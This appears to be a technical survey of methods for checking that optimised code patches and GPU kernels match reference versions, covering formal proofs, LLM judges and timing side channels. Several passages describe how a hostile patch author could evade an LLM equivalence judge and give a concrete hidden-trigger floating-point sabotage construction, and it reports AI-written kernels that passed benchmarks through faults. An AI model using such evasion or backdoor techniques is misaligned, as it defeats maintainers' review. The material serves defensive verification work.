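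The random runs only suggest pairs that might be equivalent, so an error that only rare inputs trigger cannot escape detection just because it doesn't appear in those runs. Lim and Nagarakatte tested 42 versions of the code, each planted with errors that affect few inputs. One kind of error occurred only when two 32-bit registers summed to zero. Most of the 42 versions passed the random runs, but Z3 rejected every one that did.

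The tool handles only loops with a fixed number of iterations. Its SHA-256 proof covers one block of a message, and a proof for messages of any length would need an invariant relating the two programs' states after each block. The tool also depends on the two programs sharing intermediate values, as hand-tuned versions of the same cipher do.

### Rewriting both programs towards a common form

Equality saturation proves two programs equal by applying known equations to both. The tool puts them into an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. If one program contains NOT (a AND b) and the other (NOT a) OR (NOT b), a rule for De Morgan's law puts the two expressions into the same group. Anything the programs then calculate from those expressions in the same way also becomes equal. The tool keeps every old form when it adds a new one, so it doesn't need to apply the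 rules in a particular order. It stops when no rule adds anything new, and the programs are equivalent if they are in the same group.

Yin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *HEC*, apply this to MLIR, an intermediate representation from the LLVM project that can keep the start, end and step of each loop explicit. HEC has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic. For loops, it recognises four changes:

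- unrolling, which puts several iterations into one
- tiling, which splits a loop into blocks
- fusion, which merges two consecutive loops
- coalescing, which turns two nested loops into one

A single fixed rule can't describe every unrolling, because the new loop body depends on the number of copies. HEC therefore generates a rule for each pair of loops and uses Z3 to check the rule's conditions, for example that the unrolled loops cover the same iterations as the original. The loop's upper bound can be a variable, so the proof can cover every length.

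HEC found two kinds of error in `mlir-opt`, MLIR's own optimiser. One occurred when unrolling a loop that ran from x + 10 up to 2x. The loop should not run when x = 5, but the unrolled version ran once. The other occurred when fusing two loops. The first loop copied each element of an array into the next position, and the second added 1 to every element except the first. If the first element is 5, the original loops produce 5, 6, 6, 6 and so on, but the fused loop produces 5, 6, 7, 8 because it copies elements it has already increased.

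HEC checked most of the single loop changes in under a minute. Its running time grew exponentially when Yin and colleagues unrolled loops that were already unrolled, and some of these checks timed out. When the only changes were arithmetic, it checked about 108,000 lines in 38 minutes.

The method can only prove what its rules can express. When the rules are not enough to prove equivalence, HEC reports the programs as not equivalent, although "unknown" would be the accurate verdict. Patch A would probably need a new rule, because the four loop rules don't cover its change, which depends on packing eight bytes into one number. *KestRel* (2024) uses e-graphs for a different purpose, to search the possible ways of pairing up two programs' steps and build a product program that is easy to verify.

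*Practical Formal Verification for MLIR Programs* (Tucker, Pouchet and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that does not use rewrite rules. It runs both programs partly on concrete values and partly on symbols, so its result depends little on how each program orders its operations or stores its data. It accepts only a restricted class of programs, and its running time is proportional to the number of operations they execute. The researchers used it on AMD's MLIR compilers and on hundreds of program variants from `mlir-opt`.

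| Method | Optimisations it handles | Any number of iterations? |
|---|---|---|
| Relational Hoare logic, product programs | Any whose steps can be paired with the old ones | Yes |
| CASM-Verify | Rewritten arithmetic, vector instructions and unrolling that keep many intermediate values | No, fixed counts only |
| HEC | Four loop changes and 62 rules of arithmetic and logic | Yes |
| Tucker and colleagues | Reordered operations and changed storage, in a restricted class of programs | Probably one size at a time |

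### When the patch changes the algorithm

Suppose a patch replaces insertion sort with merge sort. On the list 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort passes through 3, 4, 2, 1 and then 2, 3, 4, 1. Merge sort first sorts each pair, which gives 3, 4, 1, 2, and then merges the pairs. The two programs start and end with the same list, but no simple relation connects their intermediate states. An invariant would have to describe what each program has achieved so far, and proving it would amount to proving each program correct separately.

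It is easier to prove that two sorting programs each meet a specification of sorting than to compare them directly. The specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input. For a given list of numbers, only one output satisfies both conditions, so two programs that meet the specification always agree. The comparison needs both proofs, because even if the new version is proved correct, the old one may have a bug that makes the results differ.

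As with memcmp, callers may depend on more than the specification says. When sorting customer orders by date, insertion sort normally keeps two orders from the same day in their original sequence. A new sort that doesn't would still satisfy the specification.

Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum combines the two approaches. It contains fast routines that are hard to verify and slower versions written to be easy to verify. Mazzucato and colleagues prove that a fast routine is equivalent to its slower version, and a separate proof shows that the slower version computes the right mathematical function. This still takes substantial work, since the library's proofs about single programs cover 615 routines and run to 860,000 lines.

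Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, argue for checking new code against the old code even when the algorithm changes, because a separate specification is hard to write and an AI agent can exploit whatever it omits. Their agents rewrote functions in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and had to prove each new version equal to the old one. They produced faster, proved versions of 156 of the 189 functions, though the median speed-up was only 12%.

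One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The old version tries both keeping and skipping each element, which can take about 2ⁿ steps for n elements. The new one works backwards from the end of the list and stores, for each element, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there. This takes about n² steps. The two calculations look very different, but a simple statement connects them:

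> for every list and every previous element, looking up the answer in the new table gives the same number as the old recursion

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The old code works well as a specification because it is short, recursive and close to a mathematical definition. A C sorting routine that moves elements around in memory would be a much worse specification, so which proof method is easier depends on how the old code is written as well as on how far the algorithm has changed.

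Ye and colleagues also translated 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean before optimising them. They checked the translations only by differential testing, so their proofs show that two Lean programs are equivalent but don't guarantee that either matches the original. The study did not cover input and output or calls to code in other languages.

They also describe how to use a fast routine that is correct only on some inputs. The new function checks whether the input is one of these and runs the old code if it isn't. Patch E would become equivalent to the reference if it called the reference for every n above 4,096, and the proof would then need to cover only the shorter tags.

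### Equivalence proofs written by language models

Wang and colleagues tested whether current models can find invariants and write relational proofs. They gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. One of the languages also reversed the meaning of conditions. Each model had to split the programs into fragments and state how the fragments relate. A checker tested every step, and the SMT solver cvc5 tested any claim the model left unproved.

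The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs that the models wrote without feedback. When the models could revise their proofs after seeing the errors, it accepted 80%. The two strongest models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5, exceeded 97% with feedback. Opus 5.5 had reached 54.5% without it, so many of its rejected first attempts must have been close to a valid proof.

An accepted proof may still depend on a loop bound, because the solver checks any loop left to it only up to a fixed number of iterations. A proof that assumed patch E's loop matches the reference's could therefore pass. In the first attempts that passed, GPT-6.1-Sol left about 16% of the program statements to the solver, while GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B left about 94%, usually including every loop. Anyone who relies on one of these proofs should check that it proves the loops equivalent instead of assuming they are.

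The programs were short, with a median of 42 statements per pair. The researchers kept only pairs whose equivalence cvc5 could confirm, so the acceptance rates measure how often a model can prove a correct patch equivalent, not how well it spots a wrong one.

### Verdicts without proofs

Proofs take effort, and most languages and libraries have no formal model to base one on. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) argue that formalising arbitrary code is impractical and that a language model's verdict can be reliable enough for some uses. Their agent reads the code without running it and fills in a template, a method they call semi-formal reasoning. The template requires the agent to state what each patch changes, trace each test through the code and cite evidence for its conclusion.

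In one example, two patches print the last two digits of a year, and one of them calls `format`. An agent without the template assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, the agent looked up the definition and found the project's own `format`, which fails when given a number.

Using Opus 4.5, the method compared 200 agent-written patches, half of them correct, with the developers' own fixes and was 93% accurate. Asking the same model a single question gave 86% accuracy, and a simple measure of text similarity gave 73%. On 170 harder pairs, the agent correctly classified 93% of the equivalent pairs and 82.9% of the non-equivalent ones.

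These figures use a weaker definition of equivalence than is needed for checking a performance patch. Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if the project's tests give the same results for both. Patch B would therefore count as equivalent to the reference unless a test happened to contain its fixed value, and an agent that approved it would be marked correct.

Results under the stricter definition are older and lower. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, drawn from compiler optimisations, programming contests and a tool that searches for faster machine code. The published version (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models. The best scores in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models often relied on how similar the programs looked. *Evaluating Language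 Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) adds that a model which nearly always gives the same answer also scores about 50% on such a balanced set, so a score near 50% need not reflect any reasoning.

Newer models do better. In the study by Wang and colleagues, they gave the right verdict in 90.6% of cases when they could argue freely, although a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. When asked to judge individual claims from their own proofs, the models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that the solver refuted.

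For honest mistakes, such accuracy is useful. Suppose that 5% of patches change behaviour and that a judge performs as the agent did on the 170 harder pairs. About 1% of the patches it approves would then be wrong:

> (0.05 × 0.171) / (0.05 × 0.171 + 0.95 × 0.93) ≈ 0.0096

This calculation fails when a patch's author wants to deceive the judge. The 17% miss rate is an average over patches not designed to mislead, and a saboteur can choose a patch that the judge gets wrong. If the saboteur can query the same model and its errors are independent, there is an 85% chance (1 − 0.829¹⁰) that at least one of ten different versions of a harmful patch passes. The saboteur could also use the errors that Ugare and Chandra list to decide where to hide the harm. Their agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of libraries from their names, and noticed real differences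 but dismissed them as irrelevant.

Checking parts of the model's argument narrows this gap. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* describes a method that turns the claims in a model's explanation into formal statements and compares them with facts extracted from the code. But a language model also does this translation and can leave out an important claim.

A model's verdict of "not equivalent" is useful if it comes with a counterexample, because maintainers can run the counterexample whoever wrote the patch. A bare verdict of "equivalent" gives them nothing to run, so if the author may be hostile, the patch needs a proof that a program can check. The author can write the proof, as long as the maintainers choose the statement it must prove.

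## Checking GPU kernels and floating-point code

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor, each on its own part of the data. The data are usually tensors, arrays of numbers with a fixed shape, such as 64 rows by 512 columns. A few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, account for nearly all the computation in a large language model, and engineers and AI agents keep rewriting them for new processors and number formats. A slower trusted version, often from the PyTorch library, is therefore almost always available as a reference. The usual check runs both versions on a few random tensors of one shape and accepts the new kernel if every output is within a tolerance. This does not test rare values or other shapes, and a tolerance loose enough to allow harmless rounding can also hide real errors.

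### Faults in kernels that had passed their tests

To measure how much this check misses, Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 AI-written replacements for PyTorch modules. A public system had already accepted all of them. The researchers found that 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, had at least one fault that no choice of tolerance could excuse:

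| Fault | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returns an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN or infinity | 868 |
| Gives different results when run again on the same input | 126 |
| Does not run | 62 |
| Returns the same piece of memory on different calls | 25 |
| Causes a GPU error during the tests | 16 |

One matrix multiplication had a recorded fourfold speedup because of the fault in the fourth row of the table. It returned the same memory on every call, so a second call could overwrite the result of the first.

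The 39.5% depends mostly on NaN and infinity, and without the first row it falls to 8.7% (229 kernels). A kernel can easily lose a NaN by accident. For example, CUDA's `fmaxf(x, 0)` returns 0 if x is NaN, but PyTorch's function for replacing negative numbers with zero returns NaN. During training, a NaN often shows that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into a number hides the problem. But a project could reasonably exclude NaN and infinity from the allowed inputs, and then 8.7% is the relevant figure.

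Shah and Shrestha also ran tests that do need a tolerance. For sums of N terms, they allow an error of about 4u√N times the scale of the values, where u is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. With 4,096 terms the factor is about 0.00003, over 300 times tighter than the common tolerance of 0.01. In all, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one test of either kind. The new tests rejected 1,487 kernels that passed the standard check from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for AI-written kernels. The reverse happened with only 14. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be clearly broken, found that the result for 8 depended on the tolerance, and set 7 aside as out of scope, so a good many of the 1,487 rejections are matters of judgement.

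### One expression for each output cell

Symbolic checking replaces the random numbers with symbols. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a symbolic checker called Volta, and *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a later one called Racer. Both work on PTX, the lowest-level instruction language that NVIDIA documents. CUDA C++ and Triton, a language based on Python, both compile to PTX.

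The checker puts a separate symbol in every cell of the input tensors and runs both kernels. Additions and multiplications then build expressions instead of computing numbers, so each output cell holds an expression in the input symbols. The kernels are equivalent if their two expressions for each output cell are mathematically equal. The expressions stand for exact real numbers, so the check needs no tolerance.

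The method requires that the tensor's shape and the thread's number determine how many times each loop runs and which address each memory access uses. The checker can then run every loop to the end. Many fast kernels meet this requirement, but kernels that sort their input or pick out the largest values don't, because their branches depend on the data.

One of Racer's examples is a bug in vLLM, a program for running language models. The kernel computes a rotary embedding, which encodes a word's position in the text by rotating pairs of numbers. Take four numbers x0 to x3, and let c0 and s0 be the cosine and sine of the first angle. Models of the GPT-J type rotate neighbours together, x0 with x1 and x2 with x3. The GPT-NeoX type pairs x0 with x2 and x1 with x3. vLLM used the NeoX pairing for GPT-J models, so the first output cell came out as follows:

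```
reference     c0·x0 − s0·x1
vLLM          c0·x0 − s0·x2
difference    s0·(x1 − x2)
```

Racer sets s0 = 1, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which makes the difference 1. When c0 = 0 (an angle of 90 degrees), the reference returns −1 and vLLM's kernel returns 0. Anyone can confirm this by running both kernels on these values.

Proving a difference to be zero can be much harder. Softmax, a step in every attention layer, turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, subtracts the largest number m from every input first. For two inputs, the first fraction is:

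```
reference         e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1)
FlashAttention    e^(x0−m) / (e^(x0−m) + e^(x1−m))
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e^m gives the first. Volta handles such cases by turning both sides into ratios of polynomials and exponentials and cross-multiplying. Driscoll and colleagues prove that comparing coefficients then always determines whether the two sides are equal, for sums of terms p·e^h where p and h are polynomials in the inputs. The general-purpose solver Z3 could not prove or disprove equivalence for any output cell of their three FlashAttention kernels, even when given the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y). Volta proved equivalence for all the cells of each kernel in under three minutes. It took 46 seconds to do the same for one block of an AI-written convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

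Racer handles a wider range of expressions and tries several methods in turn. It first uses the algebra program SymPy to try to simplify the difference between the two expressions to zero. If that fails, it substitutes exact fractions for the symbols, and a nonzero result is a counterexample. If that is also inconclusive, Z3 searches for an input on which the expressions differ. Racer returns "unknown" if all three methods are inconclusive.

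Compilers can turn a call to log(x) into a long series of bit operations and polynomial steps that no algebra program would recognise. Racer has templates for such sequences and replaces each match with log(x). The proof is then about the exact logarithm and leaves out the error of the compiler's approximation.

### Reusing a proof for other cells

An output tensor can have thousands of cells, but most kernels do the same calculation in each of them on different inputs. Racer therefore proves one cell and tries to carry the proof over to the others, a technique that Vu and Tan call shape reduction. In the product of two 2-by-2 matrices A and B, two of the cells are:

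```
C[0,0] = A[0,0]·B[0,0] + A[0,1]·B[1,0]
C[1,1] = A[1,0]·B[0,1] + A[1,1]·B[1,1]
```

Replacing row 0 of A with row 1, and column 0 of B with column 1, turns the first expression into the second. Racer checks that the same renaming works for both kernels' expressions. If it does, a proof that the kernels agree on C[0,0] also covers C[1,1], because an equation that holds for all values still holds when its symbols are renamed. If the renaming fails for either kernel, Racer has to prove the cell separately or find another cell whose proof it can reuse. This prevents Racer from accepting a cell with a bug based on a proof about other cells.

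For one attention kernel with 2,048 output cells, 16 proofs were enough, and checking time fell from 205 seconds to 17. Across 40 kernels, the average fell from 14.5 seconds to 6.0. At larger shapes, most of the remaining time is spent running the threads symbolically, which shape reduction does not avoid.

### Barriers and data races

The threads of a kernel can run in almost any order. In the simple version of softmax, thread i stores e^xi in memory shared by its block. Before adding up all the stored values, each thread has to wait at a barrier, an instruction that holds each thread until all the threads in the block have reached it. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read thread 1's value before thread 1 has written it. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing determines which goes first.

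Tests often miss races because the threads happen to run in a harmless order. A symbolic checker could miss them for the same reason, since it also runs the threads in some order. Volta and Racer therefore record which thread reads and writes each memory cell and report any conflict that no barrier separates. Driscoll and colleagues used the proof checker Agda to prove that, for the kernels Volta accepts, if one order finishes without a race or a deadlock, every other order produces the same expressions, so checking one order is enough.

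A race can be harmless on one processor and cause errors on another. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial presents seven successively faster versions of a kernel that sums an array. The last three leave out barriers because the processors of the time ran threads in step in groups of 32, which NVIDIA later stopped guaranteeing. The verification tool Volta reports races in all three and proves the first four versions equivalent.

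Volta also found an out-of-bounds read in the AI-written convolution. Sixty-four threads read an array of 48 elements, and the last 16 threads discarded the values they read. The kernel gave correct results on three generations of processors, and NVIDIA's checking tool, compute-sanitizer, reported nothing.

Some kernels use atomic additions, which let many threads add to one cell without losing updates. Racer collects these additions and combines them at the next barrier or at the end of the run. It gives no verdict on a kernel that uses the old value an atomic operation returns, because that value depends on the order in which the atomic operations run. It also gives no verdict if addresses or branches depend on tensor contents, or if the kernel uses synchronisation patterns that Racer does not model.

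### Bugs in production kernels

Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. It proved 1,698 (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and reported no problem in any other. It refused 499 (20.7%) and timed out on 14. For the remaining 197, it found a counterexample, returned "unknown", or reported a race or memory error. In some comparisons, the reference was either a simple version drafted by an AI agent under the researchers' direction or the same kernel with different settings. An error common to both sides of such a comparison would go unnoticed.

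The study found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. By publication, maintainers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of the new ones. The researchers found six of the 82 by reading kernels for which Racer had returned "unknown", and Racer exposed the rest automatically. Thirty of the bugs fall into four groups, which ordinary tests tend to miss for different reasons.

The function hardshrink should return zero for inputs from −λ to λ, including the end points, and leave other inputs unchanged. A kernel in the library attorch is wrong only at the end points, which it also leaves unchanged. With λ = 0.5, for example, it returns 0.5 for the input 0.5 instead of 0. Z3 can find this input directly.

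**Uninitialised memory.** A kernel in Triton-distributed adds partial sums into a memory cell without first setting it to zero. If the cell held c from an earlier use, the result is the correct sum plus c. Memory often contains zeros during tests, so tests can miss the bug. Racer treats the old content as an unknown input, so the kernel matches the reference only if their results agree for every c.

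A kernel can write outside its output tensor and still pass a test that compares only the output. One kernel in the library flash-linear-attention processes 4,096 elements per block and writes all 4,096 results even if the output has only 64 elements. Those 64 are correct, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever is stored after the output. Racer checks the address of every write and reports the ones outside the tensor.

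A bug can produce an error smaller than the test's tolerance. To normalise an image, a kernel in FlagGems stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It later recovers v from r. Since 1/r² = v + ε, it should subtract ε, but it adds ε and gets v + 2ε. If v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the result is 1.00002. This error of 0.00002 is within the usual tolerance of 0.01, and even within the 0.00003 that Shah and Shrestha would allow for 4,096 terms. Comparing the exact expressions v + 2ε and v reveals the bug, because their difference, 2ε, is not zero.

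The researchers also assessed which bugs other methods would find. The first method is an idealised test that tries every possible tensor in a configuration that triggers the bug and compares the outputs within a tolerance. Nobody can run such a test, so its column gives the researchers' judgement of whether it would catch each bug. The figures for compute-sanitizer and Volta come from actual runs.

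| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Idealised test | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a boundary or special value | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Depends on old memory or on settings the tests never vary | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Writes outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Error is below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

The comparison favours Racer, because it includes only bugs that the Racer study found. Volta mostly failed for practical reasons. In 41 cases it did not support an instruction in the kernel, and in seven others it could not compare kernels that divided the work differently between blocks or ran in several stages. Better ordinary tests may be an easier improvement. With an independent reference and the right configuration, they would expose the 40 "other" bugs in the idealised column, which the existing tests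 missed because they skipped the relevant code, shared the faulty logic or made no comparison.

### Checking one output cell for all inputs

A full check can be too slow for a large program, so Biberstein, Devietti and Naik check a few output cells for all possible inputs (*The Output-Space Hypothesis*, 2026). They expect most bugs to affect many cells, even bugs that only unusual inputs trigger. Their tool, Dirigo, can compare a CUDA kernel directly with PyTorch code. It treats the thread number as a symbol, so one symbolic run covers all threads that take the same path. It then works backwards from the chosen cell to the inputs that affect it.

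In one example, the reference program adds up 64 numbers and applies GELU, a function that is nearly zero for large negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones. An AI-written kernel stops its summing loop one step early, so it adds only 32 of the numbers. With the benchmark's random inputs, both sums are well below zero, so GELU returns almost zero either way. In 400,000 simulated output cells, the largest difference was 0.0005, a twentieth of the tolerance. A solver can choose other inputs, such as all 1s, for which the correct result is about 64 and the kernel returns about 32.

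Dirigo checked 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed KernelBench's tests:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| All checked cells correct, with at least five checked | 3,341 |
| Timed out | 1,175 |
| Not supported | 1,872 |

Many of the programs are near copies, and the 600 faulty ones cover 68 of the benchmark's 100 tasks. Compute-sanitizer reported a problem in 295 of them, including all 131 with races between groups of threads, so it is more useful here than in the Racer study. For 226 bugs, the kernel computed wrong values. Dirigo confirmed each of these by running both programs on a counterexample, and the first cell it tried was enough for 218 of them.

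Checking a few cells is therefore an effective way to find accidental mistakes, though it could miss sabotage that corrupts a single cell out of a million. Dirigo makes such sabotage harder by choosing cells from each path that depends on the thread number, but only checking every cell rules it out. The researchers completed this full check for 1,646 programs. They estimate that it would take less than an hour on 40 processor threads for 58% of the programs without a known bug, and seven years for the slowest.

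### Solver checks and proofs for PyTorch references

*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026), presented as early work at a PLDI workshop, describes a checker that compares programs at the level of PyTorch or Triton, before they reach PTX. The checker reduces both programs to formulas about single numbers and passes these to Z3. It proved 16 optimised KernelBench kernels equivalent and confirmed bugs in two that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a constant cut to 32 bits, which caused an error about a hundredth of a typical tolerance. The researchers claim only that the checker is practical for straight-line kernels without loops.

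*ProofWright* (2025) has AI agents add annotations to CUDA code so that a program verifier can check it. On KernelBench's simplest level, this method proved up to 74% of the kernels free of memory and threading errors, but proved only 14% equivalent to their reference implementations. ProofWright's equivalence proofs cover only kernels that process each element separately, with one output per thread, according to *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026).

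In LARK, Zhang and colleagues have AI agents write complete proofs in Lean. The theorem is fixed before the agents start, so an agent that makes a mistake can only fail to prove it. One part of the proof shows that the kernel has no races. Another shows that its instructions do the same as a version divided into loops and steps, and a third connects that version to the PyTorch code by induction on the loops. LARK handled kernels well beyond what *ProofWright* could handle. On PTX, GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels. Opus 5.5 proved all five of the harder kernels that combine several operations, including FlashAttention. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had deliberately put an error.

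These proofs are expensive. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens for each PTX kernel it proved, and Opus 5.5 read 107 million for each of the harder kernels. A rejection may mean only that the agents ran out of time or money before finding a proof.

LARK also proved nine of ten kernels from well-known projects and found a race in the tenth, a softmax kernel from llm.c. One thread reads a cell that another is writing but discards the value, so no test of the output could reveal the race. The researchers first had to adapt all ten kernels, which slightly changed the meaning of nine of them, for instance by reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits. The proofs apply to the adapted versions. LARK's model also gives the kernel unlimited memory, so it would not detect the 4,032 extra writes in flash-linear-attention.

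### What exact arithmetic leaves out

Volta, Racer, Dirigo and LARK all replace floating-point numbers with real numbers, so a patch can pass all four and still give useless results. Suppose the reference is the FlashAttention version of softmax, and the patch skips subtracting the largest input to save work. The two are equal over the real numbers, but e^100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is more than the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If one of the inputs is 100, the patch divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, whereas the reference returns an ordinary fraction.

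Lower precision can do similar damage without overflow. Volta treats the conversion of a 32-bit number to 16 bits as having no effect. A patch could keep its running total in 16-bit floating point, which has 11 significant bits. Summing 4,096 ones would then give 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. Shah and Shrestha found 352 kernels that failed their test for a full-precision running total. A proof about real numbers also can't cover the 868 kernels that lose a NaN or infinity, or kernels whose atomic additions round differently on each run. Shah and Shrestha's tests for these faults take little compute and complement a symbolic proof well.

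Someone who wants to hide a fault can combine the weaknesses of the two methods. In this example, x and y are inputs:

```
t   = 1 if y equals a secret value, otherwise 0
out = correct result + 1000 · t · (((x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴) − x)
```

Over the real numbers, the long bracket is always zero, so the output is correct whatever t is. Random tests will almost never contain the secret value, so they will almost always pass too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with x = 0.5, x + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴ and the bracket becomes −0.5. If y has the secret value, the output is then wrong by 500.

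A solver that follows the floating-point rules exactly, as Alive2's does, could in principle find this input, but such a strict check suits only patches that don't need to change the arithmetic. For other patches, a reviewer should ask for an explanation of any calculation that would cancel out over the real numbers.

A proof from Racer also covers only one tensor shape and one launch configuration, which sets the number of blocks and threads. The squared-ReLU kernel in flash-linear-attention writes only the cells it should when the output has 4,096 elements, so a check at that size would miss the extra writes. Shah and Shrestha found 420 kernels that broke when the shape changed. Volta's evaluation checks even less. It compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way, so a kernel that returned wrong results only in its eighth block would pass.

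Many programs use only a few shapes, so the maintainers can check each one. For any other shape, the patch can fall back on the old kernel, as in Ye and colleagues' method.

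## Checking for timing and other side channels

Patch C returns the same answer as the reference on every input, so it passes any test or proof that only compares answers. But it stops at the first wrong byte, so its running time reveals how many bytes at the start of the tag were right. Running time is therefore a side channel, which is any way a program leaks information other than through its results.

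An attacker can use this one to forge a message. The attacker first sends the message with 256 tags that differ only in their first byte. Patch C rejects 255 of them at that byte and takes slightly longer over the other one, because it goes on to the second byte. The attacker keeps the right first byte and repeats the procedure for the second, and so on up to the sixteenth. This takes at most

> 16 × 256 = 4,096

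guesses. Without the timing, it could take up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Running times vary a little by chance, so the attacker may have to repeat each guess, but even a thousand repeats bring the total to only about four million.

Microsoft's Xbox 360 had this weakness. Free60's *Timing Attack* explains that the console used memcmp to check a 16-byte authentication code at startup, and that the times for a right and a wrong byte differed by about 2,200 microseconds. An attacker needs at most 4,096 guesses, and half that on average. MITRE's *TID-330*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites the case as a known exploitable weakness.

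### Leakage traces and constant-time code

The check has to accept a faster patch but reject one whose running time depends on the secret tag. More tests or a faster solver would not expose patch C, because new(x) = old(x) for all 2²⁵⁶ pairs of 16-byte tags. Requiring equal running times is too strict, because it would reject patch A as well as patch C.

Measured times also vary with the processor and with whatever else is running, so most checks use a leakage trace instead. The trace in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) records the address of each memory read and write and the direction of each conditional jump, but not the values stored in memory. Addresses matter because a processor keeps recently used memory in a fast cache, and one program can often work out which parts of the cache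 another program on the same machine has used.

Suppose an attacker sends the two-byte tag b = 5, 8. These are the traces for two possible values of the secret tag a:

```
reference, a = 5, 7:   go on, a[0], b[0], go on, a[1], b[1], stop
reference, a = 4, 7:   go on, a[0], b[0], go on, a[1], b[1], stop
patch C,   a = 5, 7:   go on, a[0], b[0], equal, go on, a[1], b[1], differ
patch C,   a = 4, 7:   go on, a[0], b[0], differ
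```

A program is constant-time if its trace does not depend on the secret. With p for the public inputs (here b, the length n and the two addresses) and s₁ and s₂ for two values of the secret, the condition is:

> for all p, s₁ and s₂: trace(p, s₁) = trace(p, s₂)

The name "constant-time" is misleading, because a constant-time program can take longer on some inputs than on others. Patch A takes longer for longer tags, but it is constant-time because the tag length is public.

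This condition compares two executions of the same program, whereas equivalence compares one execution of the old program with one of the new. Each execution of patch C is correct on its own, and stopping after the first byte would reveal nothing if the function stopped there for every tag. A check can therefore find the leak only by comparing executions with different secrets.

Some leaks are unavoidable. Conoly and colleagues describe a login routine that prints one message if the password is right and another if it is wrong. The routine has to branch on the outcome, so they allow its trace to depend on the user name and on whether the passwords match, but on nothing else about the passwords. The tag comparison needs the same exception, since its caller will accept or reject the message. A check should therefore compare only pairs of secrets for which the function returns the same result.

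### The refinement paradox

Refinement, which lets a patch choose among the behaviours that the reference allows, can destroy secrecy:

```
reference:   return any 128-bit number
patch:       return the secret key
```

The patch is a refinement because the reference allows every result that the patch can return. But the patch reveals the key, while another implementation of the reference could return zero every time and reveal nothing. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, calls this the refinement paradox. In his simplest version, a secret has two possible values, and a refinement removes one of them, which reveals the secret.

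Real programs leave many such choices open. If the reference returns a block of memory that includes some uninitialised bytes, a patch can put parts of a key in those bytes and still refine the reference. The C language also doesn't specify how long a comparison takes, so patch C may let the running time depend on the tag.

To fix this, Morgan adds a condition on what an attacker can work out. After each run of the new program, the attacker is left with a set of possible values for the secret. The old program must have a matching run that leaves the same set or a smaller one, so the attacker never learns more from the new program than the old one could have revealed.

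Conoly and colleagues instead specify what each open choice may depend on. The address of a new local variable will appear in the leakage trace, so the compiler may base it only on what the program has already leaked. The variable's initial contents may depend on anything, including old secrets, so the programmer has to avoid revealing them.

### A condition that allows faster code

A patch to a constant-time function should be constant-time too. But many references already leak something, and a patch to one of those should at least not leak more. For all p, s₁ and s₂ that give the same result:

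> if trace_old(p, s₁) = trace_old(p, s₂), then trace_new(p, s₁) = trace_new(p, s₂)

If an attacker can't distinguish two secrets by watching the reference, they must not be able to distinguish them by watching the patch. The patch's trace doesn't have to resemble the reference's, so the patch can be faster by any amount.

Patch C fails this condition. When b = 1, 1, both versions return 0 for the secrets a = 0, 0 and a = 1, 0. The reference has the same trace for both secrets, but patch C stops at the first byte for a = 0, 0 and at the second for a = 1, 0. If C were the reference and A the patch, A would pass because it removes a leak.

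Deng and Namjoshi, in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, use the same kind of condition for compilers. They collect every combination of two secrets and a public input for which a program's visible behaviour differs between the secrets, and require that the new program add no combination to the old one's set. This condition seems to reject a change from showing the last four digits of a credit card number to showing the whole number, because two cards that share their last four digits look the same in the old program and different in the new one. Deng and Namjoshi, however, think it would accept the change because both programs leak.

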